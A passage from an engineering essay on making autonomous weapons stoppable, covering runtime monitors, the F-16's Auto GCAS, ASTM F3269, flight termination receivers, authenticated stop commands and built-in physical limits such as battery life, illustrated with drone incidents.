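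Training will probably expose these weaknesses first. The July 2025 order calls for ranges with live fire and swarm testing, and for major exercises to include drones by 2027. Exercises stop for bad weather, stray vehicles and closed airspace, so crews will abort many flights they would complete in combat. With a standard fuze, a defect in the re-safing indicator found on one range could force crews everywhere to stop approaching returned drones until engineers fix it.

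## Independent monitors that overrule the control software

Stopping a faulty program from driving the sentry vehicle out of its patrol area takes a runtime monitor, which overrides the control program before the vehicle crosses a fixed limit. A fuze can keep a warhead from exploding near the crew, but it cannot control where the vehicle drives. A watchdog timer won't catch the fault if the program is still running on schedule.

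The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The complex controller is the program that normally drives the vehicle. It may contain neural networks, and nobody can prove that it is safe. The backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking in a straight line, which engineers can verify. The monitor switches control from the first to the second while the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. Many times a second, the parts go through the same steps:

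1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate towards the gate".
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it obeyed for one cycle.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle inside its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, this work gets no harder as the main program grows, and engineers need not repeat it when that program changes. This suits a weapon whose recognition software changes every month. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main program, even with a monitor.

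The monitor, like any other shutdown mechanism, needs its own computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of a shared operating system can defeat it. If the weapon loses the monitor's signal, its brakes should engage and its firing circuit should open.

The backup also has to suit the vehicle. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can safely keep flying.

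### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state in which this is possible "recoverable". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time, so a monitor that waited for the vehicle to reach its limit would act too late.

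For a vehicle heading straight for a boundary, the monitor may leave the program in control only while

d > vt + ct²/2 + (v + ct)²/(2a) + m

Here d is the distance to the boundary, v the speed, t the worst-case delay before the brakes take effect, c the greatest acceleration the program could command during that delay, a the braking deceleration, and m a margin for position error. The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the third gives the braking distance from the speed reached by the end of it.

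Suppose the sentry vehicle is moving at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so braking alone takes 10 metres. The delay before it brakes is half a second, made up of a tenth for the sensor, a tenth for the monitor's cycle, and three tenths for the switch and the brakes. In the worst case, the faulty program accelerates the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared throughout the delay. The vehicle covers 5.25 metres in that time, reaches 11 metres a second and needs another 12.1 metres to stop. With a two-metre margin, the monitor has to switch at least 19.4 metres from the boundary.

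If the designer forgot the delay and set the monitor to switch at 10 metres, the vehicle could cross the boundary at about 31 kilometres an hour and stop more than seven metres outside. The required distance changes quickly with the conditions:

| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s, firm ground, half-second delay | 19.4 m |
| 10 m/s, firm ground, one-second delay | 27.4 m |
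| 10 m/s, wet grass that halves the braking | 31.5 m |
| 20 m/s, firm ground, half-second delay | 56.4 m |

A formula like this works for simple motion. For an aircraft, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check whether it stays within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but that its predictions get less accurate further into the future.

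The designer also has to decide when the program gets control back. If the program regains control as soon as the vehicle is recoverable again, it may drive straight back towards the boundary, and control will flip rapidly between the program and the backup. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup keeps control for a minimum time so that the vehicle can settle. A gun needs a stricter rule. After the monitor has blocked a shot at the barracks, the firing circuit should stay locked until a person has found out why the program tried to fire.

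### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented military example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. The system uses stored terrain data to predict whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the predicted recovery path touches the terrain or a buffer above it, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

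In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. A remote operator of an autonomous weapon could be in the instructor's position, seeing the problem and giving the right order but getting no response.

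AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, counts 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so one count may be newer. AFRL states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the method works in service, but confirming the 98% figure would also require a matching count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

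The engineers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how long the system could wait, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers set a limit of 1.5 seconds, which is about 310 metres of flight at 400 knots. An activation counts as a nuisance if the aircraft could have pulled up at least that much later and still just missed the ground.

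The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026). Israel has ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over when a crash is imminent, even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a pilot on board, because a monitor with bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. An uncrewed weapon has no pilot to take over, so when its monitor is unavailable, it should lock its weapons and go to the safe state for that phase of the mission.

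### The civil standard, ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into requirements for uncrewed aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard lets a designer use a program that has not been through normal aviation checks, as long as assured parts surround it. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, it requires an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other parts use them.

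F3269 separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the backup takes over. In the sentry example, the limit is the boundary and the threshold is the line 19.4 metres inside it. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the whole system has failed, even if the backup took over on time. The designer must account for every delay between the sensor's reading and the end of the recovery.

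The standard also allows a designer to rely on the monitor only in situations where the monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a backup can correct it. On an icy slope, the sentry vehicle's monitor might detect that the vehicle is nearing the boundary, but the brakes might not hold it. F3269 therefore requires the designer to make sure that nobody uses the system on that slope.

F3269 is useful for an armed drone's flight functions. ASTM wrote it with civil approval in mind, so a weapons designer who cites it for the firing circuit would still have to work out the limits and the safe state for firing.

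### Taking control gradually

A sudden switch can be rough on a vehicle and its crew. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails that takes over by degrees. They installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can also fly under AI control, though a human pilot flew these tests. Guardrails mixes two commands:

Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

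The backup's share of control, λ, equals e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. For example, if h is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has 8% of the control five seconds from the edge of the recoverable region, 37% at two seconds, and all of it at the edge. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

In September 2024 the researchers ran 14 tests over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual fence. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complex way than the simplified model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. In earlier work, the method stopped a quadrotor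 flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual wall.

These are good results for a first trial on a full-sized jet, but 14 successes in 14 comparable tests would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 19%. The mathematical proof of safety covers the simplified model, not the aircraft.

Blending suits steering and speed but not firing, because an order to cease fire can't be partly carried out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours the Simplex switch for systems with limited computing power, partly because blended control is hard to certify formally. Small armed drones usually have limited computing power, so a plain switch is the better starting point for them.

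### False stops and missed stops

A monitor can stop a vehicle that was in no danger of crossing its limit, or fail to stop one that was. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which must almost never interrupt a pilot unnecessarily, with lift doors, which may reopen unnecessarily as long as they never close on someone. The sentry gun is more like the lift, since an unnecessary stop may lose an hour of guard duty. A ship's gun facing an approaching missile is more like Auto GCAS, since an unnecessary stop could let the missile through.

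Even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false stops when the monitor makes many checks. If the sentry's monitor makes ten checks a second, it makes 72,000 in a two-hour patrol. If one check in 100,000 wrongly shows a violation, about half of all patrols will have at least one false stop. A crew that has to walk out and reset the vehicle that often will soon want to disconnect the monitor.

The designer could require three bad readings in a row before triggering a stop. If the errors were independent, that would almost eliminate false stops, but it adds two tenths of a second to the delay. The monitor would then have to switch about three metres earlier, and the vehicle would lose a three-metre strip along the edge of its patrol area. This is worthwhile for a slow vehicle. Requiring three readings doesn't help when a sensor has frozen, because it repeats the same wrong reading.

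### When the monitor shares a faulty position sensor

Suppose the control program and the monitor both take the vehicle's position from the same satellite receiver, which places it 50 metres further inside the patrol area than it is. As the program drives towards the boundary, the monitor works correctly and overrules it when the reported position is 19.4 metres inside the boundary, but the vehicle is already 31 metres outside. The vehicle may end up 48 metres beyond the boundary, and the monitor's log will record a successful stop.

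F3269 calls for consistency checks, which compare separately measured quantities using known rules of motion. If the reported position jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second, something is wrong, because no ground vehicle travels at 500 metres a second. Adding a second satellite receiver of the same kind would not help against false signals from an enemy, because both receivers would pick them up.

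A slow drift in the satellite position is harder to catch. If the error grows by half a metre a second, no single step looks suspicious, yet the error reaches 50 metres in 100 seconds. The monitor could compare the satellite position with one calculated from a wheel counter and a compass. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels a kilometre in those 100 seconds. If the wheel-and-compass estimate is wrong by 1% of that distance, it is out by 10 metres, so the two positions differ by at least 40 metres.

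The comparison shows that one source is wrong, but not which one. The monitor should therefore treat the position as unknown, lock the gun and stop the vehicle. An enemy who can jam or falsify satellite signals can then force a stop, but that is usually better than letting the enemy choose where the vehicle drives.

### What a monitor cannot check

All the limits so far have been inequalities on something a sensor can measure. For the sentry vehicle, a full set might be:

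| Quantity | Separate measurement | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite receiver checked against wheel counter and compass | Inside the patrol area |
| Speed | Wheel sensor | At most 10 metres a second |
| Pointing direction | Sensor on the gun mount | At least three degrees from the barracks |
| Rate of fire | Recoil sensor | At most ten rounds in any second |
| Ammunition | Counter on the ammunition feed | At most 60 rounds before an operator renews permission |

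No such limit exists for whether a target is hostile or whether attacking it is lawful, because no sensor measures either. A soldier who drops a rifle and surrenders may have the same position, size and temperature as a second earlier, but it is now unlawful to shoot them.

A second recognition network could serve as the monitor and may catch some errors, but it is also a complex program that nobody can verify, and the earlier experiments showed that different networks often fail on the same images. Simple physical tests, such as speed and direction of approach, are easier to verify, but the wrong target can still pass them, as the British Tornado did when it met the Patriot's criteria for an enemy missile.

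Researchers are extending monitors to higher-level decisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on problems such as avoiding collisions. Its framework checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A computer can still calculate these things from a map and a few measurements.

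If a gun picks the wrong target, a monitor can at least limit the damage. Under the limits in the table, the gun can fire no more than 60 rounds, though the first few may be enough to kill. The monitor can also check that an operator's approval arrived, that it applies to the object the gun is tracking, and that it is less than, say, 30 seconds old. A shot at the wrong truck will still pass these checks if the operator approved that truck.

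## Stopping by command: the operator, the radio link and the termination receiver

If a monitor fails to block a bad shot, a person may still be able to prevent the next one. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to stop the weapon and send a command, which the weapon then has to receive and act on. The weapon keeps firing or moving until it does.

### The arithmetic of a four-second stop

A newspaper gave the rate of fire of the gun at Lohatla as 550 rounds a minute. That gun had two barrels, and two barrels firing at that rate get through 1,100 rounds a minute, or about 18 a second. Suppose an operator is watching such a gun by video, with a stop button within reach:

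| Step | Time in seconds | Rounds fired meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the gun is firing at the wrong thing | 2.0 | 37 |
| Decide to stop it | 1.0 | 18 |
| Reach the button and send the command | 0.5 | 9 |
| Receive the command by radio and check it | 0.4 | 7 |
| Cut the firing circuit | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 73 |

The operator's delay accounts for 64 of the 73 rounds fired. An instantaneous radio link would prevent only seven, so a designer who wants a faster stop should first work on helping the operator notice sooner. But a link through a geostationary satellite would add about nine rounds, because the video and the command would each take about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down.

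An operator would probably need more than two seconds to notice a fault. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disabled the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. They took 11 seconds to realise they had lost their airspeed readings, and they continued to misunderstand what the aircraft was doing until it hit the sea. The gun would fire about 200 rounds in 11 seconds.

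These counts measure what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm done before a person intervenes. The number of rounds a gun fires is its rate of fire multiplied by the stopping time, up to the ammunition on board. A gun that carries 200 rounds is empty after 11 seconds, so a stop command that arrives later prevents no shots. Scharre also includes the weapon's reach and the harm each shot can do.

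An operator's ability to intervene is more useful on some weapons than on others. Scharre compares two self-driving cars, each with a steering wheel and a brake. An attentive driver in a slow-moving car can keep it from running people down. At highway speed in dense traffic, the same controls give an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control". Even a good supervisor may not prevent the first mistake, because the failure may become visible only after the weapon has fired.

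Several weapons that share a fault can fire many more rounds than one weapon before the operator stops them. Suppose one operator supervises ten of these guns and all of them open fire at once after a bad software update. A single command to the whole group stops them after four seconds, by which time they have fired 733 rounds. If the operator has to stop them one at a time, with a second between commands, the last gun fires for 13 seconds and the group fires about 1,560 rounds. The group needs a shared stop command as well as the individual ones that the Pentagon's 2021 guide recommends.

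### Why operators notice late

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study how human performance had contributed to them. Hawley had worked on the Patriot since its early years and later summarised the lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Hawley's main point is that automation changed the crew's job from engaging targets to supervising a machine that did so. People are bad at this kind of supervision. They may watch a screen for hours while nothing happens, then have seconds to understand what the computer is doing, doubt it and overrule it. Hawley blamed the Army for automating functions without working out what would be left for the crew to do. Its training relied on rote drills, which taught soldiers to follow the system's prompts and gave them little of the expertise they needed to question it.

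This makes the first two rows of the table the hardest to improve. A better button does not help an operator who believes a display that is wrong. Hawley wanted the Army to redesign the crew's role so that they really supervised the system, and to train them more in judgement and less in routines. A designer can help by showing the operator data that the targeting software has not interpreted, such as a raw camera view or a second radar's track, and by sounding an alarm when that data conflicts with the software's interpretation.

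Hawley studied one weapon system and one army's training, so the findings may not apply equally to a soldier controlling a single drone from a tablet. But supervision gets harder as the number of weapons per operator rises. If an operator watches ten guns in turn for three seconds each, a gun that starts malfunctioning just after the operator looks away goes unwatched for 27 seconds and could fire nearly 500 rounds in that time.

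### What test ranges require

The best-developed form of commanded stop is the flight termination system, which American test ranges use to end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that goes astray. The Range Commanders Council, which represents the American military test ranges, sets common requirements for these systems in its *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319. Each range's safety office decides whether a vehicle needs such a system.

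The termination system has to keep working when any other system on the vehicle has failed. In the usual design, two termination receivers each have their own battery, cables and connectors, and engineers mount them as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of a rocket. The receivers may share antennas, but the part that connects them to the antennas must isolate them from each other so that a short circuit in one receiver cannot stop the other from working.

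Small vehicles may not have room for two complete sets. For some remotely piloted aircraft, the standard allows one independent termination receiver plus a termination command over the ordinary control link. The independent receiver has priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it or make it fail.

A receiver acts on a "terminate" command only after it has received a valid "arm" command, so one stray signal should not bring an aircraft down. Across 95% of the directions around the vehicle, the signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the minimum for reliable reception. The margin allows for exhaust flames, interference and an aircraft that has turned its antenna away.

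The required reliability is 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Programmes show this mainly by following the standard's design rules and passing its tests, because destroying thousands of vehicles to measure it directly would be too expensive.

Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and the termination. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 75 metres in that time. If the safety officer takes 3.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the button, as in the gun example, the missile flies 1,050 metres before the command even starts. The range has to allow for both distances when it decides how close a missile may come to a town.

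Termination can mean setting off an explosion, cutting the engine, opening a parachute or moving the control surfaces so that an aircraft can no longer glide. Any method must be irrevocable and should keep the debris within a small area.

Two rules in RCC 319 reverse ordinary engineering practice. Designers normally fit fuses to protect circuits, but the standard forbids any fuse that could disable the termination system in abnormal conditions, because stopping the missile matters more than saving a circuit. For the same reason, a watchdog that could shut down part of the system in flight needs special approval.

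The standard also keeps the decision to stop the vehicle away from the engineers who built it, who might delay to save their prototype. Range safety staff control the termination console, and the team that built the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval. The safety staff also receive data on the signal strength at each receiver, the battery voltage and whether the system is armed, so they can tell in advance whether a command is likely to work.

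A commanded termination needs power and a signal, whereas the sentry gun's relay opens when power fails. RCC 319 therefore allows an extra fail-safe mode, in which the receiver ends the flight by itself if its supply voltage drops too low or it receives no valid signal for a set time. Designers can link two receivers so that if one loses the signal, it does not end the flight while the other still receives it.

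How long the receiver is set to wait after losing the signal depends on the vehicle. Suppose a drone is flying at 50 metres a second, two kilometres from the edge of the area the range has cleared of people, and can travel another 500 metres as it falls. That leaves 1,500 metres, which the drone covers in 30 seconds, so the receiver can wait at most 30 seconds before ending the flight.

### Why most fielded weapons lack such a system

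Many fielded weapons have some kind of abort command, such as the wave-off on a loitering munition, but few have a separate receiver and battery that would still work if the main computer crashed. This is probably because battlefields lack some of what test ranges supply.

A test range has powerful transmitters that cover the planned flight path, and staff who watch one flight at a time. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes NASA's equipment for drone tests in California. The first version supported one vehicle per mission and its planned successor was to support five, whereas the Pentagon's current drone programme seeks more than 300,000 drones.

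The horizon also limits the range of the radio link. A transmitter with its antenna near the ground can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from at most about 40 kilometres away, and hills shorten that distance. A weapon that attacks beyond the horizon needs a relay aircraft or a satellite to carry its stop command, and an enemy will try to jam or destroy either one.

Test missiles often carry their telemetry and termination equipment where the warhead would go, but an armed missile needs that space for its warhead. A test range also has an empty area for the wreckage to fall in, whereas ending a flight over a city may only move the harm to another street.

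These are good reasons not to fit the complete range system to every weapon, but weaker reasons to omit an independent receiver altogether. On the sentry vehicle, a small receiver with its own battery could control the second relay in the firing circuit. It would need no explosives or cleared area, and no satellite at a range of two or three kilometres. Its cost would be easier to justify on a gun that fires thousands of rounds over its life than on a drone that flies once.

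### When the signal disappears

A designer can set up the radio link so that the weapon runs until it receives a stop command, or so that it runs only while it receives a regular permission signal, as with the hold-to-run switch.

A weapon that stops only on command cannot be recalled while someone is jamming the link. If the weapon instead needs a continuous permission signal to keep operating, it stops by itself when the signal is lost, but anyone with a strong enough jammer can then stop it. The operator also has to transmit continuously, so in war the enemy can locate the transmitter. With a stop command, the operator can stay silent until something goes wrong.

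| Response to a lost signal | What an enemy gains by jamming | What can go wrong with no enemy present |
|---|---|---|
| End the flight at once | Brings the weapon down | A short dropout destroys the aircraft, perhaps over people |
| Lock the weapons and circle | Prevents attacks until the fuel runs low | The aircraft eventually has to come down somewhere |
| Lock the weapons and return | Sends the weapon home | A navigation fault takes it somewhere else |
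| Carry on with the mission | Prevents the operator from recalling it | Civilians arrive and nobody can call off the attack |

Expensive drones are often programmed to return home if they lose contact with their operators, but this does not always work. On September 13, 2009, operators lost control of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that can carry missiles and bombs, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. As it flew towards the border with Tajikistan, the US Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which destroyed its engine with a missile. The operators regained contact as the drone came down and steered it into a mountain. The fighter served the purpose of a termination receiver, but this depended on it reaching the drone in time.

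On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an unarmed MQ-8B Fire Scout, a robot helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter was programmed to return if it lost contact, but a software fault prevented this, and it flew 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. After about half an hour, the operators regained control from another ground station and landed it safely.

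The Fire Scout shows the weakness of a lost-link plan that is only another routine in the flight software. The signal and the routine failed on the same flight, and nothing independent of the software kept the helicopter inside a boundary. A separate receiver with a timer, like those used on test ranges, could have ended the flight, but it might have brought the helicopter down on suburban Maryland.

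A designer cannot assume that when an aircraft loses its link, the rest of the aircraft still works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* describes an unarmed EQ-4B, a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk drone, which lost all its links over Afghanistan on August 20, 2011. The controller in California followed the correct procedures but could not regain contact. Radar showed that the aircraft flew on until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators found no clear cause, but whatever cut the links may also have damaged the equipment the aircraft needed to get home.

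Separate stops for firing and movement ease the dilemma. If the operator's station sends a permission signal ten times a second, the gun can lock after half a second without one, by which time it has fired at most nine rounds. The vehicle or aircraft can wait much longer before it changes course, because short dropouts are common and flying straight for 30 seconds is usually harmless. Jamming the link then prevents attacks but does not bring down the aircraft.

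That is still a real military loss, since the defenders of a command post could protect it with a jammer. A partial remedy is to replace the radio with a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind the drone, as on some drones used in Ukraine. Jamming does not affect the fibre, which can carry a stop command as easily as video. But the fibre's length limits the drone's range, and if the fibre snaps, the table above applies again.

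Another remedy is to let the drone finish the attack without a signal. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have long used software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight after a pilot has picked the target. Jamming cannot turn the drone aside during those few seconds, but the operator cannot stop it either. If the software also chooses the target, the operator may be unable to stop the drone at any point in the flight.

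### A drone with no antenna

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star, reports that Ukrainian experts and officers concluded that no pilot had guided the drone. People had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

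The investigators found no antennas on the drones used in such attacks. One drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were unencrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of target it could recognise. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report.

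The evidence is good but comes largely from one side in the war. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of what that drone's software did comes from Ukrainian officials. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

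With no antenna, none of the first four steps in the table matters. An operator who noticed the student running could not have stopped the attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) makes the corresponding legal point that when a drone loses its link to jamming, only what people decided before launch still counts when a court looks for someone to hold responsible.

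A termination receiver might not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, and commanders who want such an attack have no reason to call it off. A stop command protects against attacks that the weapon's owner does not intend. The case matters for design because it shows how cheaply a manufacturer can now leave out the radio link. A manufacturer might want to do so because the enemy cannot jam a drone that has no radio, and has no pilot to hunt.

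### Does a remote stop help the enemy?

Commanders have a serious objection to any remote stop, because an enemy may learn to send the radio command too. The White House memorandum of June 2026 reflects this concern by forbidding any arrangement that would let an adversary disable military AI.

The best evidence for the objection is an accident on March 29, 1999, when a Global Hawk surveillance drone crashed during a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes it rolling onto its back at 400 miles an hour and diving into the desert. Another Air Force team, preparing for a different test, had been trying out the termination command. That team was more than 250 kilometres away, as Norris reported at the time, but the Global Hawk was flying high enough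 to pick up the signal.

The termination system had worked correctly. According to FlightGlobal, the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the two bases were in separate areas that did not coordinate their frequencies during daily operations. The Air Force lost a $45 million aircraft because the receiver could not distinguish its own operators' signal from someone else's, a weakness that an enemy could have exploited deliberately.

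The first defense against forged commands is authentication. The receiver accepts a command only if it carries a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key, and a counter in each message lets the receiver reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an enemy who tried a thousand a second throughout a two-hour flight would have less than one chance in a trillion of guessing correctly.

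The American ranges took this route after the Global Hawk crash. Tow lists another accidental termination, that of a target missile in November 2001. He describes two older kinds of link, a standard one that used three tones in a simple sequence and one that used an eleven-character pattern of tones and was "secure but not encrypted". The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002) records that the National Security Agency helped find a security method that the ranges could accept. The ranges chose Triple DES, then a standard encryption method. The production equipment first flew in July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash.

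By March 2011 the new system had completed about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure. That is encouraging, but by itself it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 4%. The US standards agency NIST has since retired Triple DES for new encryption, so a weapon that stays in service for 30 years needs a receiver whose codes engineers can replace.

The receiver will reject a genuine stop command if its key is missing or outdated. Nobody notices until they need to stop the weapon, so the crew should send a test command before every flight. An enemy will capture some weapons and examine them, as the Ukrainians did with the unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia. If every drone in a fleet holds the same secret key, one captured drone could expose the whole fleet. Digital signatures avoid this because the drone stores only a key for checking commands, and the operators keep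 the key for signing them.

The second reply is to limit what the receiver can do. The sentry vehicle's ordinary link carries video, steering and target approvals, so an enemy who breaks into it might turn the gun on its owners. A stop receiver needs none of these functions. Its output can go to a single relay in the firing circuit, with no wire to the steering or the targeting computer, so the worst an intruder could do is open the relay and keep the gun from firing. Scharre mentions two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over a car's transmission, steering and brakes remotely. They could do this because the car's radio connection led to those functions.

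This also answers part of the objection about jamming. If a weapon already locks its gun when the permission signal disappears, an enemy doesn't need to forge a stop command, because jamming the signal has the same effect and is easier. Forged stop commands add a danger only for weapons that keep operating without a signal.

Limiting the receiver to actions that make the weapon safer is a sound principle if the designer defines "safer" strictly. Locking the sentry gun is safer in most circumstances, but making an armed drone fall or disabling a ship's gun during an attack usually is not. On a fielded weapon, the remote receiver should normally control only firing, and any movement should end in a controlled landing or halt. Someone who can establish what happened should also be able to reverse a false stop, which is not possible after termination on a test range.

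With those limits, the objection is strong against the kind of receiver the Global Hawk carried and much weaker against an authenticated lock on the firing circuit. A spy could still steal the operators' key, and a lock that fails at the wrong moment can get the soldiers the gun was protecting killed. But their own gun could also fire on them, and there are many more recorded friendly-fire incidents than publicly known cases of enemies switching off weapons by radio. Governments would have reasons to keep such cases secret, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

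The designer still has to decide who may send the command. When a missile from the Gettysburg was chasing a Navy jet in 2024, the people under attack needed a stop most but could only call for one over a voice circuit. Giving stop codes to every friendly unit nearby would shorten the first two steps, but it would also create more opportunities for theft. One compromise is to give neighbouring units a weaker code, which locks the gun for 60 seconds and works three times before the gun's own operator has to renew it. Each use would give a platoon under fire from the gun a minute to reach the operator, though a thief could use the code to lock the gun for a total of three minutes.

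## Limits that act without a command

A stop command needs a person and a radio link, and a monitor needs working electronics. If all of these fail, a weapon can still reach a limit that its designers built in. A drone comes down when its battery is flat, and a gun stops when it has fired its last round, whatever the control program is doing. These limits often act late, but some of them are very hard for a software fault to defeat. The table ranks them from the least logic to the most:

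| Limit | What has to work for it to act | What a software fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition on board | Nothing | Use it up sooner, but not add to it |
| Fuel or battery | Nothing | Make it last longer by idling |
| Self-deactivation, when an essential part such as a battery runs out | Nothing | Delay it, if software controls the drain |
| Depth or height switch | A pressure sensor and a switch | Nothing, if the switch interrupts the circuit directly |
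| Separate timer | A clock and a switch | Nothing, if the program cannot reset it |
| Self-destruct | A trigger, power and a working detonator | Block it, if software supplies the trigger |
| Boundary in a separate unit | A position sensor, a map, a calculation and a switch | Mislead it, if both units share a sensor or map |
| Timer or boundary in the main computer | The whole control program | Stop it, reset it or ignore it |

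### Why a battery is harder to defeat than a timer

Suppose a loitering drone's main computer enforces a two-hour mission limit. The limit works only if the clock runs, the program keeps checking it, the count survives a restart and the order to land gets through. If any of these fails, the drone can keep flying past the limit. For example, a program that crashes every 90 minutes and restarts its count from zero never reaches two hours.

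A drone's battery limits its flight time without a command, because the drone needs energy to keep flying and no instruction can put charge back. The battery keeps draining even if the program crashes, hangs, issues a wrong command or follows a bad specification.

Software can still change how fast the battery drains. A 600 watt-hour battery lasts two hours if flying takes 300 watts. But if a fault makes the drone land in a field and sit there using one watt, the battery lasts 25 days, and the warhead may stay armed all that time. A designer can reduce that time by wiring in a small load that the software cannot disconnect. A five-watt load shortens the flight by about two minutes and drains the landed drone's battery in about four days.

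Battery life is an imprecise limit, because a battery that has to last two hours in severe cold may last three on a warm day. A separate timer that starts at launch and can't be reset by the program can end the mission more precisely, and the battery remains as a backup if the timer fails.

Fuel also limits distance, but only roughly. A drone that can fly 30 kilometres cannot hit a town 60 kilometres away, but it can reach any point in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. Keeping it inside a patrol area of six square kilometres requires a monitor that checks a reliable position against a boundary.

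### Torpedoes that circled back

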